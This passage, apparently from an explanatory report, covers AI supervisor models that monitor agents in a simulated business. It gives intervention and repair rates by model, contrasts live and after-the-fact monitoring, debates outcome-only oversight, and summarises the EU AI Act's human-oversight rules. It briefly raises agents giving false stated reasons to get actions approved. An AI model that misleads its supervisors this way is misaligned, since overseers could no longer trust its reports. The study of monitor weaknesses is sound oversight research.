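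In that test, the supervisors reviewed each run after it had ended, knowing that it had failed. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points across 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat, and the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. In a second test, five models watched 87 runs without knowing how they would end. They saw every refund, cancellation, email, stock change and final sign-off before it took effect, and could intervene once per run.

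| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Causal repair in failing runs | Interventions in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

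The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but prevented fewer than half of the failures, so their intervention rate alone would make them look much better than they were. False alarms did little harm in this test, where 71% of runs were failing, but they would make up most interventions if failures were rare. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were failing, a supervisor with Gemini's rates would intervene in about 9.5 of them and in 79 good runs, so only about 11% of its interventions would be justified.

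GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it repaired failures after the fact, but 30.6 when it repaired the same failures live. In the live test, it tended to intervene early by making the agent read a document, which left the later decision to the agent. A company that chose a monitor because it explained past failures well could therefore get one that does poorly in live work, although only one of the four models tested both ways showed a clear gap.

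Canale and Soulis's results come from a single simulated business in which small agents made honest mistakes, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. The results support putting a check before irreversible actions. But the study didn't compare checks based on records with checks based on stated reasons, so the case for leaving stated reasons out of the check rests on the argument that a false reason then can't get an action approved.

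### Should supervisors judge only the outcome?

Zhu, Lu and Ding argue in *AI and Ethics* that an explanation should match criteria set outside the agent and make sense to a human expert. The supervisor doesn't need to know whether it also matches the agent's internal reasoning. They consider such an explanation sufficient for meaningful oversight, and often preferable to an account of the agent's inner workings. They also want designers to make use of the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Listing the last sign-in of every user of 200 licences is slow, but the supervisor can check one row quickly.

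This view has much in its favour. A company can write down "no sign-ins by any route for 90 days" and audit every cancellation against it, but nobody can yet read an agent's reasons reliably. ReplayRCA similarly gives credit for any correction that works. If an agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, a supervisor can repair the run at either step, wherever the fault began.

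In another experiment, Li and colleagues added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the written reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

The supervisor can check only the outcomes she sees, and only against the criteria someone thought to write down. In the last example of the first section, cancelling licence A met the criterion by luck, but the directory used for that decision was also wrong about licence B, which was in daily use.

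Whether this matters depends on what she does next. If the software checks B against a complete log before cancelling it, that check will prevent the cancellation, and she doesn't need to know why the agent cancelled A. But if she lets the agent cancel the other 199 licences alone because cancelling A went well, she is predicting its behaviour, so its real reasons matter. Outcome checks are therefore enough to approve a single action when there is a good record to check against, but not to decide how much unsupervised work to give an agent.

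### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interface tools. The measures must fit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

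- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly, using the available tools
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

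Article 14 doesn't mention faithfulness. A false reason could stop a supervisor from interpreting an output correctly, but the article sets no standard for explanations and no minimum share of errors she must catch. A developer might warn her about overreliance and still give her a display that lowers q₁ to 0.4. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause overreliance. It also examines how hard it would be to enforce the duty to make people aware of overreliance.

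These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that only cancels unused software would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have to adopt these safeguards voluntarily.
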